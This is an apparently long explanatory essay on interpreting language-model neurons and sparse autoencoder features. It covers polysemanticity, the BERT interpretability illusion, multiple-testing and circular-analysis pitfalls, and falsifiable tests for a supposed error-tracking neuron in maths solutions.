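Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran the best test on ordinary language in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at any token. This pushed each neuron to specialize. One responds to planning verbs such as "discuss", and another to the moral at the end of a story.

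As a test of how clean the neurons were, GPT-4o mini described each one from its top-activating examples, then used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from passages that don't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing.

They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. Each neuron in the smaller layer was now linked to about 150 of the original neurons. Neuron 310's four strongest links were to neurons active on "own", "they", "together" and "upon". These four neurons promote quite different words.

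However, the design made heavy mixing almost inevitable. Each original neuron was linked mainly to about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, so the average neuron there had to help represent about 8,192 × 20 / 1,024 = 160 original neurons. The experiment is good evidence that compression produces polysemantic neurons, but it doesn't show how many concepts a neuron in Llama or Qwen mixes.

### Sparse autoencoders

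If concepts are directions, researchers can try to recover the directions and plot those instead of neurons. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for this. From a vector of the model's activations $\mathbf{x}$, a sparse autoencoder calculates feature activations $z_j$ and then a copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the vector:

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

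Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the learned direction for feature $j$, and $\mathbf{w}_j$, $b_j$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are also learned. In the classic version, training minimizes

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term penalizes bad copies and the second penalizes active features. Newer versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest $z_j$.

In the example above, a successful autoencoder would learn three features, one for each single-concept row of the table. The subtraction feature would be active on subtraction and zero on French and addresses. Its trace would be as easy to plot as a neuron's, but would be computed from a weighted combination of both neurons.

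### Chain of thought in two small models

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, used sparse autoencoders to study how two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, process GSM8K problems. They gave each model the same problems both alone and after three worked examples. They trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, then copied some feature activations from the run with worked examples into the run without them. If these features carry useful information, the right answer should become more probable.

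In the larger model, with the larger of two dictionaries, copying two features raised the log-probability of the right answer by more than 3.2, making it roughly 25 times as likely. In the smaller model, the same procedure had no reliable benefit and often made the right answer less likely. The larger model's features were also easier to describe with an automatic method when the prompt included worked examples. The average description score was 0.056 with the examples and −0.013 without them, a statistically significant difference. For the smaller model, the scores were 0.018 and 0.016.

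Chen, Plaat and van Stein conclude that chain-of-thought prompts give larger models a more interpretable internal structure, but their evidence is weak. Description scores are correlations, so even a score of 0.056 means the descriptions predicted almost nothing. Each average comes from only 50 features. A 25-fold rise in probability may still leave the right answer very unlikely, and the study doesn't report whether the model solved more problems.

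The control experiment is also puzzling. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often raised the probability more than the features that differed most between the two runs. The study's explanation is that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But the autoencoder had about 10,000 features, most of which should be inactive on any one prompt. If the 20 random features came from the whole list, as the setup describes, most should have made no difference.

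A possible cause is that each prompt type had its own autoencoder. Feature 17 in one is unrelated to feature 17 in the other, and the main text doesn't specify which autoencoder handled the swapped features. If the software mixed up the two sets of features, the swap would have scrambled the model's state instead of transferring concepts.

The experiment can't show that features track a solution as it develops, because the activations came from layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps.

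### Problems with learned features

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations imperfectly, and the part it misses may affect the model's computation. Arora and colleagues list this error among their reasons for preferring neurons, along with splitting and absorption. In splitting, a larger autoencoder breaks one concept into several features, so "subtraction" might become separate features for money and for ages. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for digits might be inactive on 7 because another feature already covers 7. A trace of the digit feature would then have gaps unrelated to the reasoning.

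An autoencoder can also reconstruct its input well using the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Four leading designs all explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so an autoencoder could easily miss a concept as rare as a particular kind of arithmetic mistake.

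Researchers have also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some of their parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. So a feature can have a convincing description even if it owes little to training.

Features can also mix concepts. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested hundreds of autoencoders in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that the features contributing most to the total activation tend to be less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. A researcher who ranks features by activation would plot these first.

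### The case for neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by using the entries of the MLP block's output. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead.

They tested this on grammar. After "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each unit contributes to this preference, kept the units that contribute most, and set the others to their average values. If the kept units preserve the preference, they form a circuit. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of block outputs.

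With a better way of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total, preserved nearly all of the preference, and averaging out only those neurons nearly removed it. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. The neuron count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of different neurons may be lower. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

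To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found groups of neurons for "Texas", "say a capital" and other parts of this process. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, had a large effect on its own. On most of 50 such questions, varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron's activation is negative when it has this effect, so it would appear as a trough on a trace.

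This is strong evidence that a single neuron can matter to one step of a process. But the reasoning is factual rather than mathematical, and the model answers "Austin" without first writing "Texas". If the model wrote out its steps, it could read "Texas" from its own text, which might require different neurons.

Arora and colleagues also tested the model on arithmetic, again without written working, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they found at least one neuron whose contribution separated the sums ending in that digit from the rest. The AUROC was at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 when the neuron contributed less on those sums. This is consistent with the rule-like neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had already found.

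One of these, neuron 10436 in layer 28, contributes mainly to sums ending in 7. Its automatic description is about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on US presidents. The neuron looks polysemantic, with one role in history and another in arithmetic, but it could have a single role that the description misses, which is to help the model write a final 7. Some neurons may seem to respond to unrelated things only because nobody has found the right description.

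### How much of the circuit can people read?

The "Texas" circuit is less tidy than its six labeled groups suggest. The automatic search returned 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked 23 by hand because their descriptions were especially meaningful. The diagram omits the other 234. Changing the group labeled "state" did not alter the model's top answer, so at least one label doesn't predict what its neurons do.

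Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. This is sensible if the aim is to find what is specific to one task, but the excluded neurons may still be necessary and would also be active in many maths solutions. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

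An autoencoder may produce readable features that differ from the model's own units, while a neuron circuit uses those units but leaves most of them unexplained.

### Training models with simpler neurons

Another approach is to train a model whose neurons are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest model, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

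On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. One circuit chooses the quotation mark that closes a string. It uses one neuron that is active on any opening quotation mark and another whose activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then carries this information to the end of the string.

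Gao and colleagues found the circuits by searching for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with everything else held at its average. This search can find a set that does the task differently from the full model. Similar pruning can even find a small circuit for a nonsense task, such as writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A part can also have a different role in the pruned circuit than in the full model.

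At least one circuit passed a more demanding test. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far to track how deeply a Python list is nested. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the intact model did make them.

Sparse models are far from usable on worked maths solutions. They are very inefficient to train and run, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. They also can't directly explain a model already trained in the ordinary way, although Gao and colleagues report early attempts to link sparse models to ordinary ones.

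### One trace among hundreds

If hundreds of neurons share a computation, the model can contain a clear signal that no single neuron's trace reveals. Suppose 400 neurons each have an average activation 0.1 higher at wrong steps than at right ones, with a standard deviation of 1 across steps. One of these neurons would separate wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.53, and its trace would look like noise. If the neurons vary independently, the sum of all 400 would have an AUROC of 0.92. Real neurons often vary together, so the gain would usually be smaller, but combining many weak signals could explain why probes on the whole residual stream detect errors that nobody has linked to a single neuron.

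A flat trace is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't doing a calculation. A clear peak shows when one neuron is active, but not how much it contributes to the calculation. Neuron 8079 contributed an unusually large share, which the researchers learned only by changing its activation. For a neuron in a known circuit, a more informative plot would show its contribution to the next token's logit alongside the combined contribution of the circuit's other neurons, since a neuron with a clear peak might supply only 2% of the total.

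## How can selected neurons and examples mislead?

A published trace usually shows one selected neuron on one or two selected solutions. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and thousands of solutions to choose from, a striking trace can turn up by chance. Even a real pattern may hold only for the kind of text in the dataset.

### One neuron, three meanings

BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes whole sentences instead of generating text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each collection, they listed the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly.

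On the Quora questions, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to be about songs. The sentences that activated it most asked for the meaning of "Angel" by Eric Clapton and of a song by Johnny Cash. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences opened with a date, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who saw only one of these collections would have described the neuron clearly and confidently, but the description would have depended on the collection.

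Two annotators looked for a pattern in lists of ten sentences, without knowing whether each list held the sentences that most activated a neuron or ten random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron lists, but in only 4 of the 29 random lists. A neuron's top sentences therefore usually shared a pattern, but the pattern changed with the collection they came from. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

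Bolukbasi and colleagues also made lists for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons in the layer. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of these 33 lists. A pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit, because arbitrary mixtures produce such patterns just as often as neurons do.

This happens partly because BERT places sentences with similar meanings near each other, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences farthest out in any direction therefore tend to be neighbors and resemble each other, whatever the direction stands for. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in a country are often close together and may share a dialect, but "north" doesn't mean that dialect, and the northernmost towns of another country will share something else. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared distances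 and found that the top sentences in lists with a pattern were more like close neighbors than those in lists without one.

GSM8K is a narrow collection too, so even a neuron that has nothing to do with arithmetic will have top examples full of sums.

It is uncertain how strongly the illusion affects the neurons in most maths studies. The BERT "neurons" are entries in a whole layer's output, read at a special token that stands for the sentence, rather than hidden units of an MLP block. Arora and colleagues expect MLP hidden units to line up better with single concepts.

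### Neurons tied to one token

The illusion may not affect some neurons. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia. Such a neuron's value vector has an unusually large dot product with one token's output embedding, so the neuron mainly promotes that token. Neo and colleagues argue that it should do so in any kind of text.

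They also took their prompts from The Pile, a large mixture of books, code, academic papers and other sources. All 50 sets of top prompts included text from at least two of these sources, and 43 drew on three to six. This makes it less likely that a pattern comes from one source.

The argument is sensible, but Neo and colleagues didn't test it by comparing a neuron's top examples across separate datasets. They accept that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text. They also studied only each neuron's highest activations.

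We can know which token a neuron promotes without knowing what activates the neuron. In GPT-2 Large, one neuron promotes "number". One attention head helps to activate it in phrases like "debuted at number one", and a different head does so in phrases like "passport number". Similarly, a neuron labelled "=" could promote that token in maths solutions, computer code and web addresses, so the label wouldn't be evidence that the neuron is specific to calculation steps.

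### How many neurons would fit by luck?

The researcher found neuron 609 in Qwen2 1.5B, which has 28 layers with 8,960 neurons each, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024). That makes 250,880 neurons in total.

Suppose a researcher has ten correct and ten incorrect solutions, averages each neuron's activation over each solution, and looks for neurons that separate the two groups perfectly. Suppose also that no neuron's activity has any relation to correctness. If we rank the 20 solutions by one neuron's average, the correct ones could occupy any ten of the 20 ranks. There are $\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$ ways to choose those ranks, all equally likely. Only two of them separate the groups perfectly, with the correct solutions either all at the top or all at the bottom. The expected number of perfect neurons is therefore

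$$250{,}880 \times \frac{2}{\binom{20}{10}} = 250{,}880 \times \frac{2}{184{,}756} \approx 2.7.$$

With three solutions of each kind, $\binom{6}{3} = 20$, so one neuron in ten separates them perfectly by luck.

| Solutions of each kind | Chance of perfect separation for one neuron | Expected number of perfect neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 25,088 |
| 5 | 1 in 126 | 1,991 |
| 10 | 1 in 92,378 | 2.7 |
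| 15 | 1 in about 78 million | 0.003 |

A neuron can make a persuasive figure even if it separates the two kinds of solution imperfectly. With ten solutions of each kind, we should expect about 377 neurons to have an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 by chance.

These expected numbers are the same whether or not the neurons are correlated, because the expected total is the sum of the individual chances. Correlation only changes how the lucky neurons are spread across experiments. If the neurons were independent, about 93% of such experiments would find at least one perfect neuron. If they instead came in groups of 100 identical copies, about 97% would find none, and most of the rest would find 100. So finding 100 perfect neurons may be little better evidence than finding one.

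If a researcher tries five ways to summarize a trace, the expected number of perfect matches rises further, from 2.7 to about 13.6. The five summaries could be the average activation, the maximum activation, the activation at the last token, the activation at equals signs and the share of tokens with activation above zero.

Finding far more than 2.7 perfect neurons would be evidence against luck, but it wouldn't show that any of them responds to errors. The incorrect solutions might be longer or come from harder problems, and thousands of neurons could reflect length or difficulty instead.

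The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for running many tests, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 250,880 neurons, the new threshold is about one in five million. With ten solutions of each kind, the probability that a neuron separates them perfectly by chance is one in 92,378, so no neuron could pass. The researcher would need at least 13 of each, and with 13, only a neuron that separated them perfectly would pass.

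A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the findings. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this for sparse autoencoder features using "knockoffs". A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that keeps its statistical relationships with the other features but carries no extra information about the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its knockoff. The method selected 129 features at a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them could be false, but it can't identify which ones.

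There is no equivalent standard procedure for neurons. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as something statisticians could develop.

### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional scenes. It had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests.

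*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models has the same weakness, and others that are harder to fix. As an equivalent of the dead salmon, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained BERT model with random weights. Some of its internal measurements correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove these results.

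Comparing a trained network with random ones can remove much larger effects. The researchers trained probes to read sentiment from each layer of the normal BERT, using 1,000 sentences, and did the same for 100 copies with random weights. They then calculated

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The probe on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but it was not statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random networks at any layer.

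A random network can do this well because its input vectors for "wonderful" and "awful" still differ, and some of that difference remains after the random layers. The trained BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. In probes for parts of speech, the trained model's middle layers did beat the random networks.

The same thing could happen with a maths trace. A network with random weights receives the same input vector at every "=", so some of its neurons will probably peak there. On a solution with one equation per step, these neurons would seem to follow the steps, even though the network can't do arithmetic. Comparing a trained neuron with these random ones would show how much of the trained neuron's pattern comes from the text alone.

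A fair comparison with random networks has to repeat the whole search in each one. If the trained neuron is the best of 250,880, the researcher should compare it with the best neuron in each random network, because an average neuron was not selected in the same way. Even a trained neuron that outscores the best random ones may respond only to "=", since training can produce symbol detectors too.

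The researchers' main concern is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, which statistical corrections can't fix. In their example, two units, A and B, both copy the same input, and the output is on if either unit is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one with only B. Someone who happened to plot A first could cite that perfect match as evidence that A is the unit responsible. Switching A off wouldn't change the output, because B would still be on, and this could wrongly suggest that A does nothing. To find out that both units matter, someone would have to force each one on while the input is off.

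### Testing a neuron on the data that chose it

A researcher who finds a perfect neuron among 250,880 might report that it separates the 20 solutions with an AUROC of 1, and that the odds of this happening by chance are one in 92,378. Those odds are correct for a neuron chosen in advance, but almost meaningless for one chosen because it separates these 20 solutions. If the neuron separated them only by chance, its expected AUROC on 20 new solutions is 0.5.

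Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". For *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues read all 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). They don't think all 57 were wrong in their main claims, because the distortion may be small or affect only a side result.

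The distortion can also be very large. In one demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used brain scans of people who viewed pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. They used all the data to select locations in the scans that differed between conditions, before splitting the data into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier seemed to identify both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy. The accuracy was about the same when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

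Selecting the locations without using the test half reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%. The original analysis had shown a real effect for the type of object and a false one for the task, and the two had looked equally convincing.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they train a probe on selected neurons. Splitting the solutions into training and test sets doesn't help if they chose the neurons using all the solutions. Dong and colleagues avoided this in their steering tests by finding the neurons with problems they didn't use in the test.

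Circular analysis can also exaggerate a real effect. In a simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a brain region was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected locations that were more active in A than in D, then used the same data to compare A with B. Some locations qualified partly because noise had raised their activity in A, so A looked more active than B. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, four times the expected rate.

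A researcher could make a similar mistake with neurons by selecting those that are more active at wrong subtractions than at correct steps, then using the same solutions to show that they respond more to wrong subtractions than to wrong additions. The comparison favors subtraction because the neurons were selected using those same wrong subtractions.

Choosing which part of a trace to test can also be circular. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes an early study whose researchers chose the time windows after looking at the recordings. It adds that researchers often alternate between preliminary plots and tests for months, until they lose track of which came first. The same problem arises when someone notices that a neuron's activation is higher in the last fifth of the wrong solutions and then tests only that fifth.

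Sorting the data by a neuron's starting level causes another error. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in a group of brain cells, then divide the cells by their initial activity. The cells that started low seem to increase, but an unusually low measurement is partly luck, so the next one will tend to be higher anyway. Similarly, if a researcher picks solutions in which a neuron's activation starts very low, the activation will probably rise later in the solution, whether or not the rise is related to the reasoning.

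### Curves that rise and fall together

A figure may plot a neuron's activation above another curve, such as the model's uncertainty, and show both rising and falling together over 300 tokens. If each value is close to the one before it, the curves contain far fewer than 300 independent observations, so the figure can make the evidence for a relationship look stronger than it is.

In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) defines pseudoreplication as the error of treating related measurements as independent. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

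Smoothing makes the problem much worse. The correlation between two unrelated traces of pure noise, each 300 tokens long, typically has a magnitude of about 0.06. Replacing each value with a 20-token moving average raises this to about 0.21. Neighboring averages share 19 of their 20 values, so each smoothed trace has only about as much independent information as 22 separate measurements.

If a model's 250,880 neurons were pure noise, roughly 6% of their smoothed traces, or about 15,000, would have a correlation stronger than 0.4 with any given smoothed curve. Without smoothing, we would expect none. A researcher who picked the best match would see two curves that appeared to move together through the whole solution.

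Raw traces can also be somewhat smooth, because nearby tokens often belong to the same equation or sentence. Any neuron whose activation drifts up or down over a solution will correlate with the step number, which only increases, but also with the number of words written, the number of digits so far and anything else that accumulates.

### Showing only the peaks

A figure of selected peaks in a neuron's activation doesn't show how often the neuron is just as active elsewhere. Suppose the activation exceeds 3 at 40 of 50 wrong digits and at 400 of 20,000 other tokens. A figure showing six of those 40 wrong digits would be accurate, but it would make the neuron look like an error detector. Only 40 of the 440 activations above 3, or 9%, are at wrong digits. The figure would also leave out the ten wrong digits where the activation didn't exceed 3.

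The full range of activations can reveal regularities that a top-ten list misses. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, then counted how often each token appeared in each group. On the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of the neuron-token pairs had such a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance.

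Only about 1.6% of the pairs had a steady trend in the same direction in all four collections. That is far more than chance would produce, so some of BERT's neurons have a consistent relationship with particular words. But most of the trends depended on the collection, as the top-ten lists did.

A neuron with a clear pattern may also be unimportant to the model. Radford and colleagues' "sentiment neuron" has one of the most persuasive displays in the field, but a later study cited by Leavitt and Morcos found that removing it had minimal effect on the network's ability to label sentiment. The neuron carries information about sentiment, but the other units apparently carry enough of it for the network to do the task without that neuron.

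Leavitt and Morcos cite similar results from image networks, where neurons that respond selectively to one class of picture were no more important to accuracy than neurons with no obvious pattern. They also trained networks to have fewer selective neurons and found that performance could even improve. They acknowledge that removing one neuron at a time can underestimate its role if others compensate, but a network that never developed the selective neurons can't have relied on them. These results show that how easily people can describe a neuron is a poor guide to how much the network uses it, though they are about image classes and don't settle whether selective neurons matter in maths.

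### Naming a neuron after seeing its plot

People can see patterns that aren't there. In the BERT experiment, at least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random lists. One annotator recorded about 0.56 patterns per list, while another recorded 1.6.

A researcher who names a neuron after seeing its plot can easily mistake noise for a meaningful pattern, because many other patterns would also have led the researcher to name it. Suppose the researcher would be impressed by a neuron that peaks at the start of each step, at the end of each step, at the longest step, just before a correction, or in any of six other places. If each pattern has a 5% chance of appearing in noise, and the patterns are independent, the chance that at least one appears is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The finished figure shows only the pattern that appeared, so readers don't learn that nine others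 would also have counted.

Leavitt and Morcos compare this use of pictures to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in an inkblot. A vivid image can make researchers feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the image is faithful to it, so they advise researchers to be most skeptical of the results that feel most intuitive. They mainly recommend making falsifiable claims, which some possible result would prove wrong.

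They show how to strengthen a claim in four stages, using the example of neurons that respond selectively to a feature. The table adapts their stages to a supposed error neuron.

| Strength | Claim | Problem or advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | This neuron is central to how the model handles mistakes. | "Central" is so vague that no result could refute it. |
| Weak | If the model detects mistakes, some neuron should be more active at wrong steps. | Luck alone would supply such neurons. |
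| Average | If the model needs this neuron to detect mistakes, removing it should make the model miss more of them. | The claim is testable, but removing any active neuron might have this effect. |
| Strong | Removing this neuron should make the model miss more wrong subtractions, with little effect on anything else. If the information is instead spread over many neurons, removing a direction across them should do more damage. | Each explanation predicts a different result. |

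The claim "This neuron tracks the reasoning" belongs in the top row until someone specifies where the neuron should be active, where it should not, and how large the difference should be. Activations on new solutions can then contradict the claim.

Selected examples are still useful for suggesting hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and they point out that a visualization doesn't have to test a hypothesis itself if it suggests one that other methods can test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Researchers need some idea of what a neuron might do before they can write a precise prediction about it, and looking at striking traces is an easy way to get ideas.

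Nikankin and colleagues got the idea for their labels from a few heat maps, then tested the labels by removing neurons, so the evidence for the labels doesn't rest on those heat maps.

Selected examples are harder to defend when a figure is the only evidence and the reader doesn't know how the researcher chose it. The same trace would be much more surprising from a neuron picked at random than from the best of 250,880. If the caption gives the number of neurons searched, the number of solutions and the rule for choosing between them, a reader can at least estimate how many equally good traces would have appeared by chance.

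## What tests would show that a neuron tracks a step or an error?

A researcher can test whether a neuron tracks a step or an error by predicting how it will behave on problems that weren't used to find it. Suppose someone has searched a model's 250,880 neurons and found one with high activation at several wrong results. The tests below could show whether it tracks errors. They use subtraction because wrong results are easy to write, but similar tests would work for a neuron that is thought to track a step.

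### Pairs that differ in one token

The researcher uses one set of problems to choose which neuron to test, the sign of its response and a threshold, such as an activation above 2 at the wrong result. They write these choices down before looking at the test problems, which have different numbers, names and wording.

The test texts come in pairs that differ in one token, such as "21 - 15 = 6" and "21 - 15 = 1". Because each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, activations before the changed token should be the same in both texts, and any difference there points to a software mistake. The comparison therefore starts at the changed token. If the model splits numbers into single digits, for example, the comparison of "158" and "168" starts at the second digit. The researcher also has to choose the position to compare in advance.

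Adding "21 - 20 = 1" and "21 - 20 = 6", where the same digits swap roles, separates a response to the error from a response to the digit 1. If $a(1 \mid 15)$ is the activation at the digit 1 after "21 - 15 =", the effect of the error is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(a(1 \mid 15) - a(6 \mid 15)\big) + \big(a(6 \mid 20) - a(1 \mid 20)\big)\Big].$$

If a neuron's activation is 3 at every 1 and 0 at every 6, the two differences are 3 and −3, so $E$ is 0. If its activation is instead 3 at wrong results and 0 at right ones, both differences are 3, so $E$ is 3.

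### Surprise, symbols and words

Wrong results are usually improbable, so a neuron that responds to them may be tracking surprise rather than error. One control uses arithmetic problems for which the model assigns a right and a wrong result the same probability, say 0.4 each, so that both are equally surprising. But the model may not have computed the right answer to such problems, so even a real error neuron could fail to distinguish the two results. Another control is a right result in an improbable form, such as "21 - 15 = six". A surprise neuron should respond to "six", but an error neuron should not.

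The researcher can also put the same symbols where they aren't meant as arithmetic, as in "The wifi password is 21 - 15 = 1", and write the same mistake in words, as in "She had 21 and gave away 15, which left one."

A test of a supposed step neuron should include text that uses the words of reasoning but contains no reasoning steps. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this control to a learned feature, using a prompt to write "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without calculating anything. The feature was less active than when the model simply answered the question, so these words alone don't explain its activity.

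A pass mark is most useful if the researcher sets it before the test, as Ma and colleagues did for their "reasoning features". A text without reasoning counted against a feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A reworded piece of reasoning counted against the feature if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

The table shows invented results for five neurons. Each figure is the share of 100 test texts in which the neuron's activation at the result exceeded the threshold.

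| Neuron | Wrong "1" after "21 - 15 =" | Right "1" after "21 - 20 =" | Right but improbable "six" | False sum in a password | Wrong result in words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 83% | 9% | 84% | 7% | Responds to the digit 1 |
| B | 85% | 6% | 81% | 78% | 83% | Responds to improbable tokens |
| C | 85% | 6% | 8% | 80% | 7% | Responds to false sums in symbols |
| D | 85% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 80% | Marks wrong results of subtractions |
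| E | 12% | 11% | 13% | 12% | 12% | Was probably a lucky find |

With 100 separate problems, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for a share of 85% and about 3 points for one of 10%, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. Judged by the first column alone, A, B, C and D look like the same kind of neuron. The results support only a narrow label even for D, which would need to pass similar tests on wrong additions, miscopied numbers and wrongly chosen operations before "error neuron" was a fair name.

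The test texts contain mistakes that the model might never make, so the researcher should also test D on the model's own solutions. They can train one classifier to find wrong results from the token, its position and its probability, and a second from those three features plus D's activation. If adding D raises the AUROC on new problems from 0.80 to 0.90, D carries information about errors that the other features don't provide, but if the AUROC stays at 0.80, D adds nothing to them.

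### Scoring a description

A verbal description such as "active on wrong digits" is a prediction about which tokens activate the neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, scored such predictions with three measures:

- Precision is the share of the texts fitting the description that activate the neuron.
- Recall is the share of the texts activating the neuron that fit the description.
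- F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and is high only if both are high.

For the earlier example of a neuron with high activation at 40 of 50 wrong digits and 400 of 20,000 other tokens, the description "active on wrong digits" has a precision of 40/50, or 0.80, and a recall of 40/440, or 0.09. Its F1 is 0.16. (For someone using the neuron to detect errors, the names swap: the detector has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.09.)

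The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, the share of tokens on which the prediction is right. The description correctly predicts whether the neuron is active on 19,640 of the 20,050 tokens (98.0%), but predicting that the neuron is never active would be correct on 97.8%.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the largest GPT-2 model, all of which had scored at least 0.8 under the original method. On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so they did not help predict which descriptions would do well.

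The reason is that half of the original method's test passages were the ones that activated the neuron most, and only five were random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but five random passages will rarely include "2001", so the test will usually miss the mistake.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 such measures into one mathematical framework and tested each one. They started with a good description of a neuron, represented as a list of the inputs that fit it, and either deleted half of the list at random or doubled its length by adding random inputs. Both changes make the description worse, so a reliable measure should give it a lower score each time. The table applies these tests to an imaginary neuron that is active on exactly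 50 wrong digits among 20,050 tokens.

| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 wrong digits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Only 25 of them | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 99.9% |
| All 50, plus 50 random tokens | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 99.8% |

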